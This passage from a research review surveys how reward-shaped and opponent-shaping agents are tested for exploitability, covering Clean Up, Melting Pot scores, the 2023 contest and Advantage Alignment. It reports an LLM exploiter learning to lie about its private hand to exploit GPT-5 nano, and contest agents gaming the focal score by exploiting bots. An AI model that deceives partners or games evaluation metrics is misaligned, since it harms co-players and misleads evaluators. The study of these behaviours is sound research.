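Guo, Fang and colleagues ran a mixed-population test in *OpenSocialJax* with five agents, each running on a different model: Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6-Sol or GLM-5.3-Flash. None of the agents was reward-shaped, so the test illustrates how to design such an experiment, but its results don't show how shaped agents would fare.

In the arena's version of Clean Up, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. Claude's agent wrote in one note, "D never cleans. My best role is clearing G0", where G0 is a type of waste. Claude's return fell far below what Claude agents earned in an all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

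When Claude played Commons Harvest only with copies of itself, it kept the orchard productive for much longer than the other models did. In the arena, where it played alongside other models, it soon noted that "Apples held back mostly go to others". It still picked apples at their most valuable stage but no longer left them to regrow. The mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as the other models' own teams had, and Claude's return fell to its co-players' level.

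Claude kept cooperating in Clean Up but stopped in Commons Harvest, probably because one agent can clean enough for others to benefit, while apples that one agent leaves on a tree can be taken by four others. Under the definition of exploitation used here, Claude's loss counts only in Clean Up, where it was still cooperating.

The arena did not measure the invader's gain. It tested only one mixture, with one agent of each model, and compared each model's return with its return in a team made up only of that model. In the invented table, this corresponds to comparing 130 with 20. To measure the gain, Guo, Fang and colleagues would have needed to place, for example, one DeepSeek agent among four Claude agents and compare its return with that of the Claude agent it replaced.

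The models also differed in skill. In single-model teams, DeepSeek spent more than twice as many steps as Claude making tools for each waste tile it cleared or lightened, and it often remade a tool it had just lost. The DeepSeek agent may have stopped cleaning partly because it was bad at cleaning. The researchers avoided this problem in their Schelling diagrams by using one model throughout.

Both experiments rotated the seats, but with three episodes per game, no model could play in all five. Each episode also had its own map and hidden rules, so the effect of a seat cannot be separated from the effect of the map.

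### Training an exploiter

Testing every mix of shaped and selfish agents probably underestimates how much an outsider can gain, because selfish agents that trained only with one another have had no practice with cooperators. A stronger test is to freeze the shaped agents' policies and train a new agent among them on its own extrinsic reward. Because the other agents are fixed, an ordinary learning algorithm can treat them as part of the environment and search for the best response, the policy that earns the most against them.

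In the invented example, the new agent might learn to earn 150 while the four shaped agents earn 70 each. The new agent's gain would then be 50 instead of 30, and each shaped agent's loss would be 30 instead of 20.

If the exploiter earns a high return, the shaped agents are exploitable, but a low return may only mean that the exploiter failed to learn. In the five-player public goods game, four players with a guilt weight of 0.5 stop contributing if the fifth always free-rides, and everyone ends up with a payoff of 1. A tester who tried only a constant free-rider would wrongly conclude that nobody can profit from these players.

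Now suppose they play many rounds and the fifth player free-rides in half of them, chosen at random. A guilty player gains 0.1 in utility by contributing when the fifth player contributes and loses 0.025 by contributing when it free-rides. This averages to a gain of 0.0375, so all four keep contributing. The fifth player averages 3.2 per round, compared with 3 if it always contributed, and the others average 2.7. The fifth player could free-ride in almost four out of five rounds before the others had a reason to stop contributing.

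Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, found a similar problem in trained agents. They used a two-player version of Coins to test POLA and their own method, BRS, which both aim to produce agents that cooperate with cooperators and retaliate against defectors. Against an opponent that always went for the nearest coin, whoever owned it, an agent that never retaliated averaged −0.31. BRS agents averaged −0.11 and POLA agents −0.03, so the POLA agents seemed the hardest to exploit.

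The next test used tree search as the opponent, which chose each move by simulating many possible continuations of the game against the agent. Against BRS agents, the search always cooperated because it found no better option. Against POLA agents, it defected some of the time and earned more than it would have by always cooperating. BRS therefore ranked above POLA, the reverse of the result with the weaker opponent.

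Tree search could try out moves on the agent before choosing one, an advantage few real rivals would have. But it only approximates the best response, so it may have missed weaknesses in BRS agents.

In the earlier mixture test, a selfish agent earned 130 among the four shaped ones, so a best response to them must earn at least that much. If a trained exploiter earns only 110, its training has failed, and its low return isn't evidence that the shaped agents resist exploitation. The tester can start some exploiters from the selfish policy and others from scratch, and train them until their returns stop rising. It also helps to train the same kind of exploiter against agents that clean unconditionally. If it can't learn to free-ride on them, its failure against the shaped agents is little evidence of their robustness.

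A test for exploitation should rank exploiters by their own returns and then check who lost. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a series of exploiters against their agent, DUOS, and retrained DUOS after each one. Every exploiter learned to maximise its own return, but the researchers weighted each one in the retraining by how badly DUOS did against it. Both measures give the same ranking in Matching Pennies, where one player wins what the other loses. In a Prisoner's Dilemma they can differ, because an opponent can cause large losses without gaining anything.

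The retraining cut DUOS's exploitability in Matching Pennies from 0.376 to 0.144 but did not clearly change its tournament score in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Letting the shaped agents keep learning

An experiment with frozen shaped agents shows whether their current behaviour has a weakness, but not whether they would correct it with further training. To find that out, the tester repeats the experiment while the agents continue to train on their shaped reward.

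Whether shaped agents keep contributing alongside a free-rider depends on what the shaped reward encourages. In the public goods game, players that keep half their reward would continue contributing alongside a constant free-rider no matter how long they trained, while players with a guilt weight of 0.5 would learn to stop. A test with frozen policies could show the same loss for both in the first few rounds, so the test would have to let the players continue learning to tell them apart.

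Agents may also adapt without further training. A network that remembers earlier rounds can respond to a co-player's behaviour even though its weights are fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. This gives the agent some protection, but an exploiter can also take advantage of how it adapts.

One way to do so is extortion, a strategy that makes cooperating the partner's best choice but keeps most of the benefit. Suppose that two players repeat the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with its rewards of 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one defects. An extorting player might cooperate with the following probabilities:

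| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the extorting player cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the partner defected | 1/2 |
| Only the extorting player defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the partner always defects, both players soon earn 1 per round. If the partner always cooperates, the extorting player cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while the partner averages 1.91. The partner does best by cooperating, although it would earn 3 if both players always cooperated. The cooperators' loss has to be measured from full cooperation, because a tester who compared 1.91 with the 1 from mutual defection would miss the exploitation.

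In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against many randomly chosen fixed strategies, until it could recognise a strategy and adapt to it within 100 rounds. They then stopped training this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, which adapted by cooperating on unfair terms.

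Two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate, and both became more cooperative over time. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes the same change from extortion to cooperation between agents that take each other's learning into account.

A frozen test would have shown only the exploitation. But the agents that reached cooperation had both been exploiters, and the original victim stayed frozen, so the experiment doesn't show that an exploited agent would recover if it could keep learning.

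Weis and colleagues also found that agents learned to cooperate when they spent half their training episodes with fixed strategies and half with another learning agent, but learned to defect when they were told whom they were facing. Labels that reveal who is selfish could similarly change the result of a mixed-population test, so the tester should leave them out unless agents would have that information in actual use.

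After the shaped agents have trained beside an exploiter, the tester should put them back in an all-shaped group. If each agent earns 60 instead of 100, they have protected themselves but now cooperate less with one another.

### Agents that steer how others learn

A capable co-player can exploit the learning process itself. In opponent shaping, an agent learns to steer how others learn. Unlike reward shaping, this changes the co-players' behaviour rather than the reward formula, and the agent doing it usually trains on its own extrinsic reward.

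*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides the methods into two families. One began with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary learner improves its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ stands for its own policy and θ₂ for its opponent's current one. As *LOQA* (2024) explains, a LOLA agent instead improves

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an ordinary learner takes its partner's behaviour as given and learns to defect. A LOLA agent can see that if it rewards cooperation with cooperation, its partner's next step will be towards cooperating. LOLA agents therefore learned tit-for-tat.

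LOLA looks only one step ahead and assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. It also needs the opponent's policy or a model of it. POLA, which tree search exploited in Coins, is a later refinement of LOLA.

The other family learns from experience how its behaviour affects opponents over many updates. Its best-known member is M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping; Lu and colleagues, 2022), which treats each complete game as a single move in a longer game and learns which policy to play next. Training it requires opponents that can be repeatedly reset to their starting point. A successor, SHAPER, uses one network with a memory both to choose moves within a game and to adapt its play across games.

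*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) compared several of these methods in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation is worth −1 to each player. The table shows how each method performed against a selfish naive learner.

| Agent facing the naive learner | Its average reward | Naive learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|
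| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |

LOLA improved both players' results. M-FOS scored higher than it would have under mutual cooperation, but left the naive learner barely better off than before. When two M-FOS agents played each other, they averaged −1.01 each, close to full cooperation, so a group of identical M-FOS agents would look cooperative.

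Lee and colleagues' DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping) shows the same contrast with less information. After each match of 20 rounds, a separate network uses the agent's own experience to update the agent's policy. During play, it has no access to the opponent's policy, rewards or learning method. Lee and colleagues trained this network against copies of DUOS and naive learners in equal numbers, plus some opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected.

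In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner each began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Over all the matches, DUOS averaged 3.96 per round and the naive learner 0.90, which is less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual defection. When DUOS played a copy of itself, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds.

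Lee and colleagues then repeated the games with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had won the learner's cooperation by changing its own policy over time. This kind of exploitation appears only when both sides are learning, so a tester who saved the finished exploiter and ran it against new agents would have missed most of the effect.

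The tournament also shows why returns are a better measure than wins. DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet it had the highest average return. An agent that beats its opponent by 2.10 to 1.30 still earns less than it would from mutual cooperation. But average returns depend on which agents take part. In Chicken, DUOS ranked first until the researchers added SHAPER, when it fell to third. A tester who uses several kinds of co-player should therefore report the return against each.

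Testers also need to check adaptive opponents before relying on them. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce published results, setting a standard in advance for most of the existing methods. LOQA met the standard in one of three runs with its published settings and in no runs with the settings in its released code. Another method, Advantage Alignment, failed in all six runs. Lee and colleagues therefore left both methods out of the tournament.

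*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment as suitable for complicated games with more than two agents and limited observation. The failed reproduction doesn't rule this out, because it concerned only the Prisoner's Dilemma, for which no code was available. A tester using the method in Clean Up would still have to show that it can steer an ordinary learner before concluding anything from its failure to steer a shaped one.

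Most of this evidence comes from two-player games with selfish opponents. In Coins, DUOS ended up learning much like an ordinary agent, and Lee and colleagues leave Harvest and Clean Up to future work. Their results therefore don't show whether an opponent shaper would gain more from reward-shaped agents than a simple free-rider does. Against the reward-sharing players in the public goods game, it would gain no more. It could gain more against moderately guilty players, because an exploiter has to learn how often it can free-ride before they stop cooperating.

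Such a test also has to run long enough for agents to influence their co-players. Lee and colleagues note that the agents developed by Zhou and colleagues needed about 25 episodes to do this in Coins, while the tournament matches lasted only 16.

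## Does a high Melting Pot score show cooperation or exploitation?

A high Melting Pot score shows that a group of agents earned a lot among unfamiliar co-players. It doesn't show whether those co-players also earned a lot, so both cooperators and exploiters can score well. Melting Pot is still useful for testing shaped agents because it supplies co-players that researchers would otherwise have to train for their own mixed-population tests, but a tester has to report more than the standard score.

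### How the test works

Each test, or scenario, combines a game with a background population of bots. The agents under evaluation are the focal population. Their developers can train them in the game for as long as they like, using any rewards, including shaped ones, but never with the bots. The agents don't train during the test.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots, and the scenario tests whether the focal agents still cooperate with a few unfamiliar bots present. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the focal agents have to recognise and adapt to the bots' behaviour. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* explains the need for both modes with the example of a self-driving car company, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

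The tester fills each focal seat by drawing an agent at random from the focal population. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, one agent can fill several seats in the same episode, so a group that relies on one specialist cleaner may have no cleaners or three.

The designers train the bots on special rewards, such as a reward for cleaning, and combine the resulting behaviours with simple code. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans only when other players are cleaning. No bot has trained against the agents under evaluation, so the bots are a weaker test than an exploiter trained against those agents.

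### What the score leaves out

The main score is the focal per-capita return:

focal per-capita return = (sum of the focal agents' extrinsic returns) / (number of focal agents)

The formula leaves out the background players' returns. The designers chose this measure because it is easy to interpret and allows comparisons between algorithms across the whole suite. They note that the total return of all players would not work in zero-sum games, where it is always zero because one side wins what the other loses. This is a good reason not to use total return as the only score for the suite, but it doesn't justify ignoring the background players' returns in Clean Up or the Prisoner's Dilemma, which are not zero-sum.

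The designers propose two secondary measures for practical applications. The background per-capita return can show whether focal agents harm the bots around them, and the inequality of the bots' returns can show whether the harm or benefit falls on a few of them. The 2021 paper calculates inequality after replacing negative returns with zero, so a bot that lost heavily counts the same as one that earned nothing.

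Normalisation makes the main score harder to interpret. Melting Pot rescales returns so that the worst agent in a scenario scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained in that scenario against its bots, rather than against the shaped agents as in the previous section. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the bots always cooperate, a score of 1 therefore usually means that an agent did as well as one trained to take advantage of them.

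In Coins, the random agent did so badly that every other agent appeared to do well. For example, if the random agent's return were −100 and the best agent's were 10, an agent that earned 0 would score 0.91. *Melting Pot 2.0* reports that none of its agents had learned to cooperate in Coins.

### What each scenario rewards

*Melting Pot 2.0* has nine scenarios for Clean Up, six for an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma and ten for a two-player version. Before they meet, players in both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma collect resources that stand for cooperating or defecting. The table groups the scenarios by what a focal agent has to do to score well. Scenarios are numbered from 0.

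| What earns a high score | Clean Up | Prisoner's Dilemma, eight players | Prisoner's Dilemma, two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking advantage of cooperators | 0, 7 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Limiting losses to free-riders or defectors | 1 | 2 | 2, 7 |
| Cooperating with conditional cooperators | 4, 5, 6, 8 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Taking turns, or a mixture of the above | 2, 3 | – | 0, 8, 9 |

The first row has the clearest examples of a score that rewards exploitation. In scenario 0 of the eight-player game, one focal agent joins seven bots that always cooperate. The 2021 paper states the aim: "The objective of a rational focal visitor is to exploit them." *Melting Pot 2.0* describes the scenario more cautiously. A visitor doesn't know at first that the bots will never retaliate, but defecting still earns the most.

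In scenario 7 of Clean Up, two focal agents join five bots that start cleaning once enough others are cleaning. The bots then keep one another cleaning, so the focal agents can "safely free-ride" for the rest of the episode. The description says that at least three focal agents must clean to get the bots started, which is puzzling because the scenario has only two.

Scenario 0 of Clean Up is less clear-cut. Three focal agents join four bots that clean most of the time, rarely eat apples and never react to free-riding. The designers point out that the group's total is highest if the focal agents only eat. This is free-riding, but the bots eat so few apples that they would gain little if the focal agents helped clean. A shaped agent that keeps cleaning here lowers its own score with little benefit to anyone.

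In other scenarios, the bots can exploit the focal agents. In scenario 1 of Clean Up, three bots eat and never clean, so the four focal agents have to do all the cleaning and still get back to the orchard before the apples are gone. The selfish exploiter did no better than a random agent here, which inflates other agents' normalised scores. In scenario 7 of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the bot cooperates for a while and then defects, so it exploits an agent that always cooperates.

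A high score is better evidence of cooperation when the bots retaliate. Suppose a focal agent plays 50 rounds of the two-player game with the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). In scenario 3, the bot cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects for good. The agent earns 150 by always cooperating and only 54 by always defecting. In scenario 4, the bot tolerates one defection, so an agent that defects once can earn 152. But an agent that doesn't know which bot it faces risks losing 96 points to gain 2.

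Clean Up's conditional cooperators work similarly. In scenario 4, the bot cleans only while at least two others do, and in scenarios 5 and 6 the bots require three. The bot in scenario 8 cleans for the first 200 steps regardless of what the others do. The focal agents can therefore free-ride briefly, but they earn more if some of them clean too.

The turn-taking bots in scenarios 2 and 3 of Clean Up alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating, and the best response is to clean while they eat. In scenarios 8 and 9 of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the bot defects until the focal agent punishes it by defecting, and then plays tit-for-tat, so it keeps defecting against an agent that can only cooperate.

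### Reporting both returns

The next table applies the same payoffs to the first three scenarios of the eight-player game. It assumes that every player meets every other player once and either fully cooperates or fully defects. In the actual game, players can meet repeatedly and mix cooperation and defection.

| Scenario | What the focal agents do | Each focal agent earns | Each bot earns |
|---|---|---|---|
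| 0: one focal agent, seven cooperating bots | Cooperate | 21 | 21 |
| | Defect | 35 | 18 |
| 1: seven focal agents, one cooperating bot | Cooperate with everyone | 21 | 21 |
| | Defect only against the bot | 23 | 0 |
| | Defect against everyone | 11 | 0 |
| 2: six focal agents, two defecting bots | Cooperate with everyone | 15 | 31 |
| | Defect only against the bots | 17 | 7 |
| | Defect against everyone | 7 | 7 |

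In scenario 1, the focal agents gain only 2 points each by defecting against the bot, but the bot loses all its points. The main score would rise by about 10%, which a reader could easily mistake for slightly better cooperation. The bot's loss would also be hard to see in the total for all eight players, which falls by only 4%, from 168 to 161.

The bots' returns need equally careful interpretation. In scenario 2, they fall from 31 to 7 when the focal agents stop cooperating with the bots. Those bots were defecting, so the focal agents were protecting themselves rather than exploiting anyone. A high return for the bots can mean that they are exploiting the focal agents, which is how they earn 31 in this scenario.

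A tester should therefore report both returns for each scenario, what the bots were doing, and what the bots earn when cooperators fill the focal seats (21 in scenario 1). The tester should also report raw returns beside any normalised scores.

An average over scenarios can't replace this breakdown. Over the three scenarios in the table, agents that always defect average 17.7 points, agents that always cooperate average 19, and agents that cooperate with one another but defect against every bot average 25. The bots in the other three scenarios punish this last group by retaliating, but an agent that can tell which bots will retaliate has no reason to cooperate with the others.

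The 2021 suite also included a universalization test, which fills every player slot with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved like it. The test detects an agent that always free-rides in Clean Up, because its copies leave the river dirty, but it misses agents that cooperate with copies of themselves and exploit strangers.

### How agents with a team reward scored

Both Melting Pot papers compared selfish agents with "prosocial" agents trained on a team reward. The prosocial agents scored lower overall, although in Clean Up they were the only agents to score significantly better than random. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, they also scored best in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

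Some prosocial agents in the 2021 tests did about as well as selfish agents in training but scored close to random among the bots. This happened in the Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, where players do best by making the same choice but disagree about which is better. The paper attributes the low scores to the agents having learned only to cooperate, which made them exploitable by defectors. The games don't quite support that explanation, because a forager in the Stag Hunt, as in the earlier version, gains nothing from its partner hunting alone, and Bach or Stravinsky has no option to defect. The low scores are better evidence of poor coordination with strangers than of exploitation.

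The 2021 paper also found that the bots earned more, on average, with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. This could mean either that the prosocial agents cooperated well or that the bots took advantage of them. The comparison left out resident-mode scenarios to have enough bots in each sample. It therefore doesn't show how a lone cooperative bot fares among a focal majority, the situation where the bot in the table lost everything.

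### What won the 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public contest in 2023 in which more than 100 teams competed for this score. The contest used Clean Up, the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players with different favourite berries do best if they all plant the same kind. In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls for reward and can knock one another out of the game. Teams developed their agents with 22 public scenarios, and the organisers ranked 23 finalists on 51 hidden ones. Eight teams beat the best earlier result.

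The organisers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page defines as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". But the ranking depended only on focal return. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with poor returns. In one video from Territory: Rooms, two focal agents knocked out the only bot and then shared the territory. This takeover harmed the bot but was not exploitation, because a player that is out of the game can't go on cooperating.

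The problem was worst among entries that followed hand-written rules, one of which won the contest. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the winning agents opened Territory: Rooms with a fixed series of moves. If a neighbour didn't make the same moves, they treated it as an outsider and tried to knock it out. In Clean Up, two of them did the cleaning but left for the orchard when they saw enough other players in the river. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they preferred the resources that stand for defecting. That preference probably didn't win them the contest, since their entry did worst in this game among the eight entries that Trivedi and colleagues analysed in detail. The top two teams owed their places to excellent results in a few games.

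The appendix also describes focal agents using the bots' willingness to reciprocate in Clean Up. They lined up to identify one another, cleaned until a bot joined in, and then left to eat while the bot cleaned. According to the appendix, this isn't necessarily antisocial. Whether it was exploitation depends on how many more apples the bot would have eaten if the focal agents had kept cleaning.

The Melting Pot score influenced the design of one entry that used reward shaping. In Clean Up, its agents trained on the group's average reward plus a bonus for cleaning. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the team thought the ideal strategy was to cooperate with fellow focal agents and defect against the bots. Because its agents couldn't easily tell the two apart, the team trained them to cooperate with everyone instead.

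Trivedi and colleagues concluded that ranking teams game by game and using several measures of social welfare would have discouraged these strategies. They had expected trained agents not to exploit the difference between focal and background players, but had not accounted for hand-written agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest, held in 2024, that used language-model agents and again tested focal agents on hidden scenarios.

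*Beyond the high score* (2025) estimates separate cooperative abilities for each 2023 entry from its scores and the demands of each scenario. This gives more detail than a single ranking, but the scores are still focal returns, so an entry that did well by exploiting the bots would get credit for cooperative ability.

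## Can shaping resist exploitation and still produce cooperation?

An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, but one that stops cooperating at the first defection can end a good partnership over a single mistake. The table shows both problems in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using the earlier rewards of 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. The middle column gives the results when each strategy plays a copy of itself after one player has defected by accident.

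| Strategy | Average per round with a copy, after one mistake | Average per round against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.5 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat, but forgives one defection in four | 3 | 0.75 |
| Defect for good after one defection (grim trigger) | 1 | 1 |

If one of two tit-for-tat players defects, they retaliate in turn forever, alternately earning 5 and 0. A player that occasionally forgives ends this cycle and loses little against a defector, which averages only 2 and would earn more by cooperating. But if the player forgave more than a third of defections, its partner could exploit it by defecting every other round.

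### Tit-for-tat in longer games

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can see whether its partner cooperated. In a game like Coins, it sees only its partner's movements and has to work out whether they count as defection. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built agents for such games using a method called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. The agents begin by cooperating, respond to defection and then try to restore cooperation.

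The method uses self-play to train two policies, a cooperative one with a team reward and a defecting one with each agent's own reward. The resulting agent follows the cooperative policy and keeps a running total, called the debit, of how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperative play. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k steps, then returns to cooperating. It chooses k so that the partner's expected loss exceeds what the partner gained.

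In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner gains 2 points by defecting once and loses 2 points, compared with cooperation, in each round of mutual defection. One round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so the agent defects for two rounds. A partner that cares enough about later rewards then does better by always cooperating. In two-player games such as Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents resisted exploitation when paired with defecting partners and with selfish learners.

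If the threshold is low, errors in the estimated gains can lead the agent to punish a partner that did nothing wrong, while a higher threshold lets the partner take more before the agent responds. The method also depends on the cooperative policy being a fair standard. In Clean Up, a partner might clean at a different time than the cooperative policy would, and the agent could mistake this for defection.

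In larger groups, it is harder to punish only the free-rider. In the five-player public goods game, a free-rider gains 0.4 by withholding its contribution. If one of the four contributors responds by withholding its own, the free-rider loses 0.6, which is enough to deter it. But the other three contributors also lose 0.6 each and now face two players who aren't contributing. If they respond by withholding too, cooperation collapses. A punishment beam that hits only one player avoids this problem, but players who leave its use to others become second-order free-riders.

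### Rewarding an agent for reciprocating

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat needs a cooperative policy before play begins. Zhou and colleagues train agents called Reciprocators on extrinsic reward plus a reciprocal reward, so that they learn to reciprocate while their opponents are also learning.

The method first measures influence, the difference between what an agent can expect after another agent's action and what it could expect on average over the actions that agent might have taken. The Reciprocator then keeps a balance for each co-player:

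new balance = old balance + co-player's influence on the Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on the co-player

At each step, it receives

reciprocal reward = old balance × Reciprocator's influence on the co-player

Suppose a co-player in Coins takes the Reciprocator's coin, and the Reciprocator loses 2 points. If the co-player took such coins half the time, the expected loss was already 1, so the co-player's influence is −1 and the balance falls from 0 to −1. If the Reciprocator then lowers the co-player's expected return by 1, it receives a reciprocal reward of (−1) × (−1) = 1 and the balance returns to 0. Raising the co-player's expected return by 1 would instead have given it a reward of −1. If the co-player had helped, the signs would be reversed, and the Reciprocator would be rewarded for raising the co-player's return.

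Lerer and Peysakhovich's debit measures the partner's gain, whereas the Reciprocator's balance measures its own loss. A Reciprocator can therefore punish a co-player that harmed it but gained nothing, even though that harm wouldn't count as exploitation.

Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1. One opponent, M-MAML, learns a starting policy that anticipates how both players will update.

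| Opponent | Reciprocator's average reward | Opponent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 |
| M-MAML | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |
| Another Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 |

Only M-FOS earned more than the Reciprocator, and it gained just 0.02 over mutual cooperation. It had taken far more from naive learners in the same game. The reciprocal reward therefore removed almost all of the exploitation, even though M-FOS had trained on thousands of earlier training runs.

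In Coins, the researchers used only naive learners and Reciprocators as opponents. A naive learner paired with a Reciprocator learned to prefer coins of its own colour, and both earned positive rewards. M-FOS also did well against naive learners, but by reaching the coins first. Two Reciprocators also learned to collect their own coins, earning about 8 points per 32 steps. Zhou and colleagues compare this with about 2 points reported for a version of LOLA that has to model its opponent.

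As a naive learner settles into cooperating, its actions become predictable, so its influence as measured by the method falls towards zero and the Reciprocator stops being rewarded for reciprocating. In one run, the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner at this point. This harm made its reciprocal reward negative, the partner defected more often, and the Reciprocator returned to cooperating before the cycle repeated.

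This could be worse with a partner that never retaliates, such as a frozen agent trained to cooperate unconditionally. Once the Reciprocator's defections became predictable, they would no longer count as influence, so little would discourage them. With a constant defector, the same effect would probably protect the Reciprocator, because it would fall back on its extrinsic reward and learn to defect. Zhou and colleagues tested neither kind of partner. They slow the adjustment by estimating expected behaviour from several past episodes, which also makes the estimate harder for an opponent to manipulate.

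### Advantage Alignment for language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used a similar idea without changing the reward. Their method, Advantage Alignment, is a form of opponent shaping that changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent would normally expect. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A¹. Advantage Alignment uses

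A¹(now) + βγ × A²(now) × (discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages)

where A² is the opponent's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term and γ is the discount factor. Suppose that cooperating now costs the agent 1 and benefits its opponent by 3, and set β and γ to 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 1, the total is −1 + 3 = 2, so training makes cooperating more likely. If they add up to −1, the total is −1 − 3 = −4, and training makes it less likely. The agent learns to help when things have gone well for it and to withhold help when they have gone badly.

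The researchers trained language models to play against themselves, with an earlier version of the model as the opponent in about half of the games. Each game had ten rounds. They used three games:

- **The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma**, with neutral labels for the moves so that the model would be less likely to recognise it.
- **Split No-Comm**, in which two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both know all the values.
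- **Trust-and-Split**, in which two agents divide coins. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors decides which agent values each coin at 10 and which at 1. Each agent sends one message before they make their claims.

In Trust-and-Split, the pair does best if the agents report their hands honestly and the one that values the coins more takes them all. The next table shows the average per round for ten coins when each agent has the better hand half the time. A greedy agent always claims everything, and if both agents do this, each gets five coins.

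| What the agents do | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Only the first cooperates | 25 | 52.5 |
| Both are greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |

A greedy agent gains only 2.5 by exploiting a cooperator, but the cooperator loses 25. The cooperator would recover just 2.5 of that loss by becoming greedy too. Doing so would cut the greedy agent's earnings from 52.5 to 27.5, so retaliation is useful here mainly as a deterrent.

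Ordinary training on each agent's own reward made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the agents reported their hands honestly but still claimed all the coins. Agents trained on a team reward, the sum of both agents' rewards, cooperated fully with one another. But when Piche and colleagues paired them with the greedy agents in a mixed-population test, the greedy agents exploited them easily and earned the maximum reward.

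Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and with the team-reward agents, but almost always defected against greedy ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat and lost only the first round to a constant defector. Over ten rounds, they would earn 9 points against it, compared with 10 for always defecting. In Split No-Comm, they earned about 86% of the reward available from full cooperation.

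The agents' willingness to forgive depended on the game. In one Trust-and-Split example, an agent claimed all the coins after its partner had done so, then returned to cooperating once its partner did. In Split No-Comm, a single defection could lead to defection for the rest of the game. The same training rule therefore produced behavior resembling tit-for-tat in two games and a grim trigger in Split No-Comm, where one mistaken claim could greatly reduce the agents' rewards.

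Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish agents against frozen opponents. The agent trained against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, learned to exploit its opponent after roughly 150 training steps, sometimes by lying about its hand, while those trained against Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate. The GPT-5 nano test was a single run, but it shows that this kind of exploiter can succeed in Trust-and-Split. A closer control would have been to train an exploiter against the team-reward agents, where greed earns only 5% more reward than cooperation, so it is harder to discover.

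The exploiter test used only the six of eight training runs in which Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate well, so it shows that a successful agent can resist exploitation but not that the method reliably produces one. Lee and colleagues failed to reproduce Advantage Alignment with smaller networks in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is another reason for caution.

### Reputation

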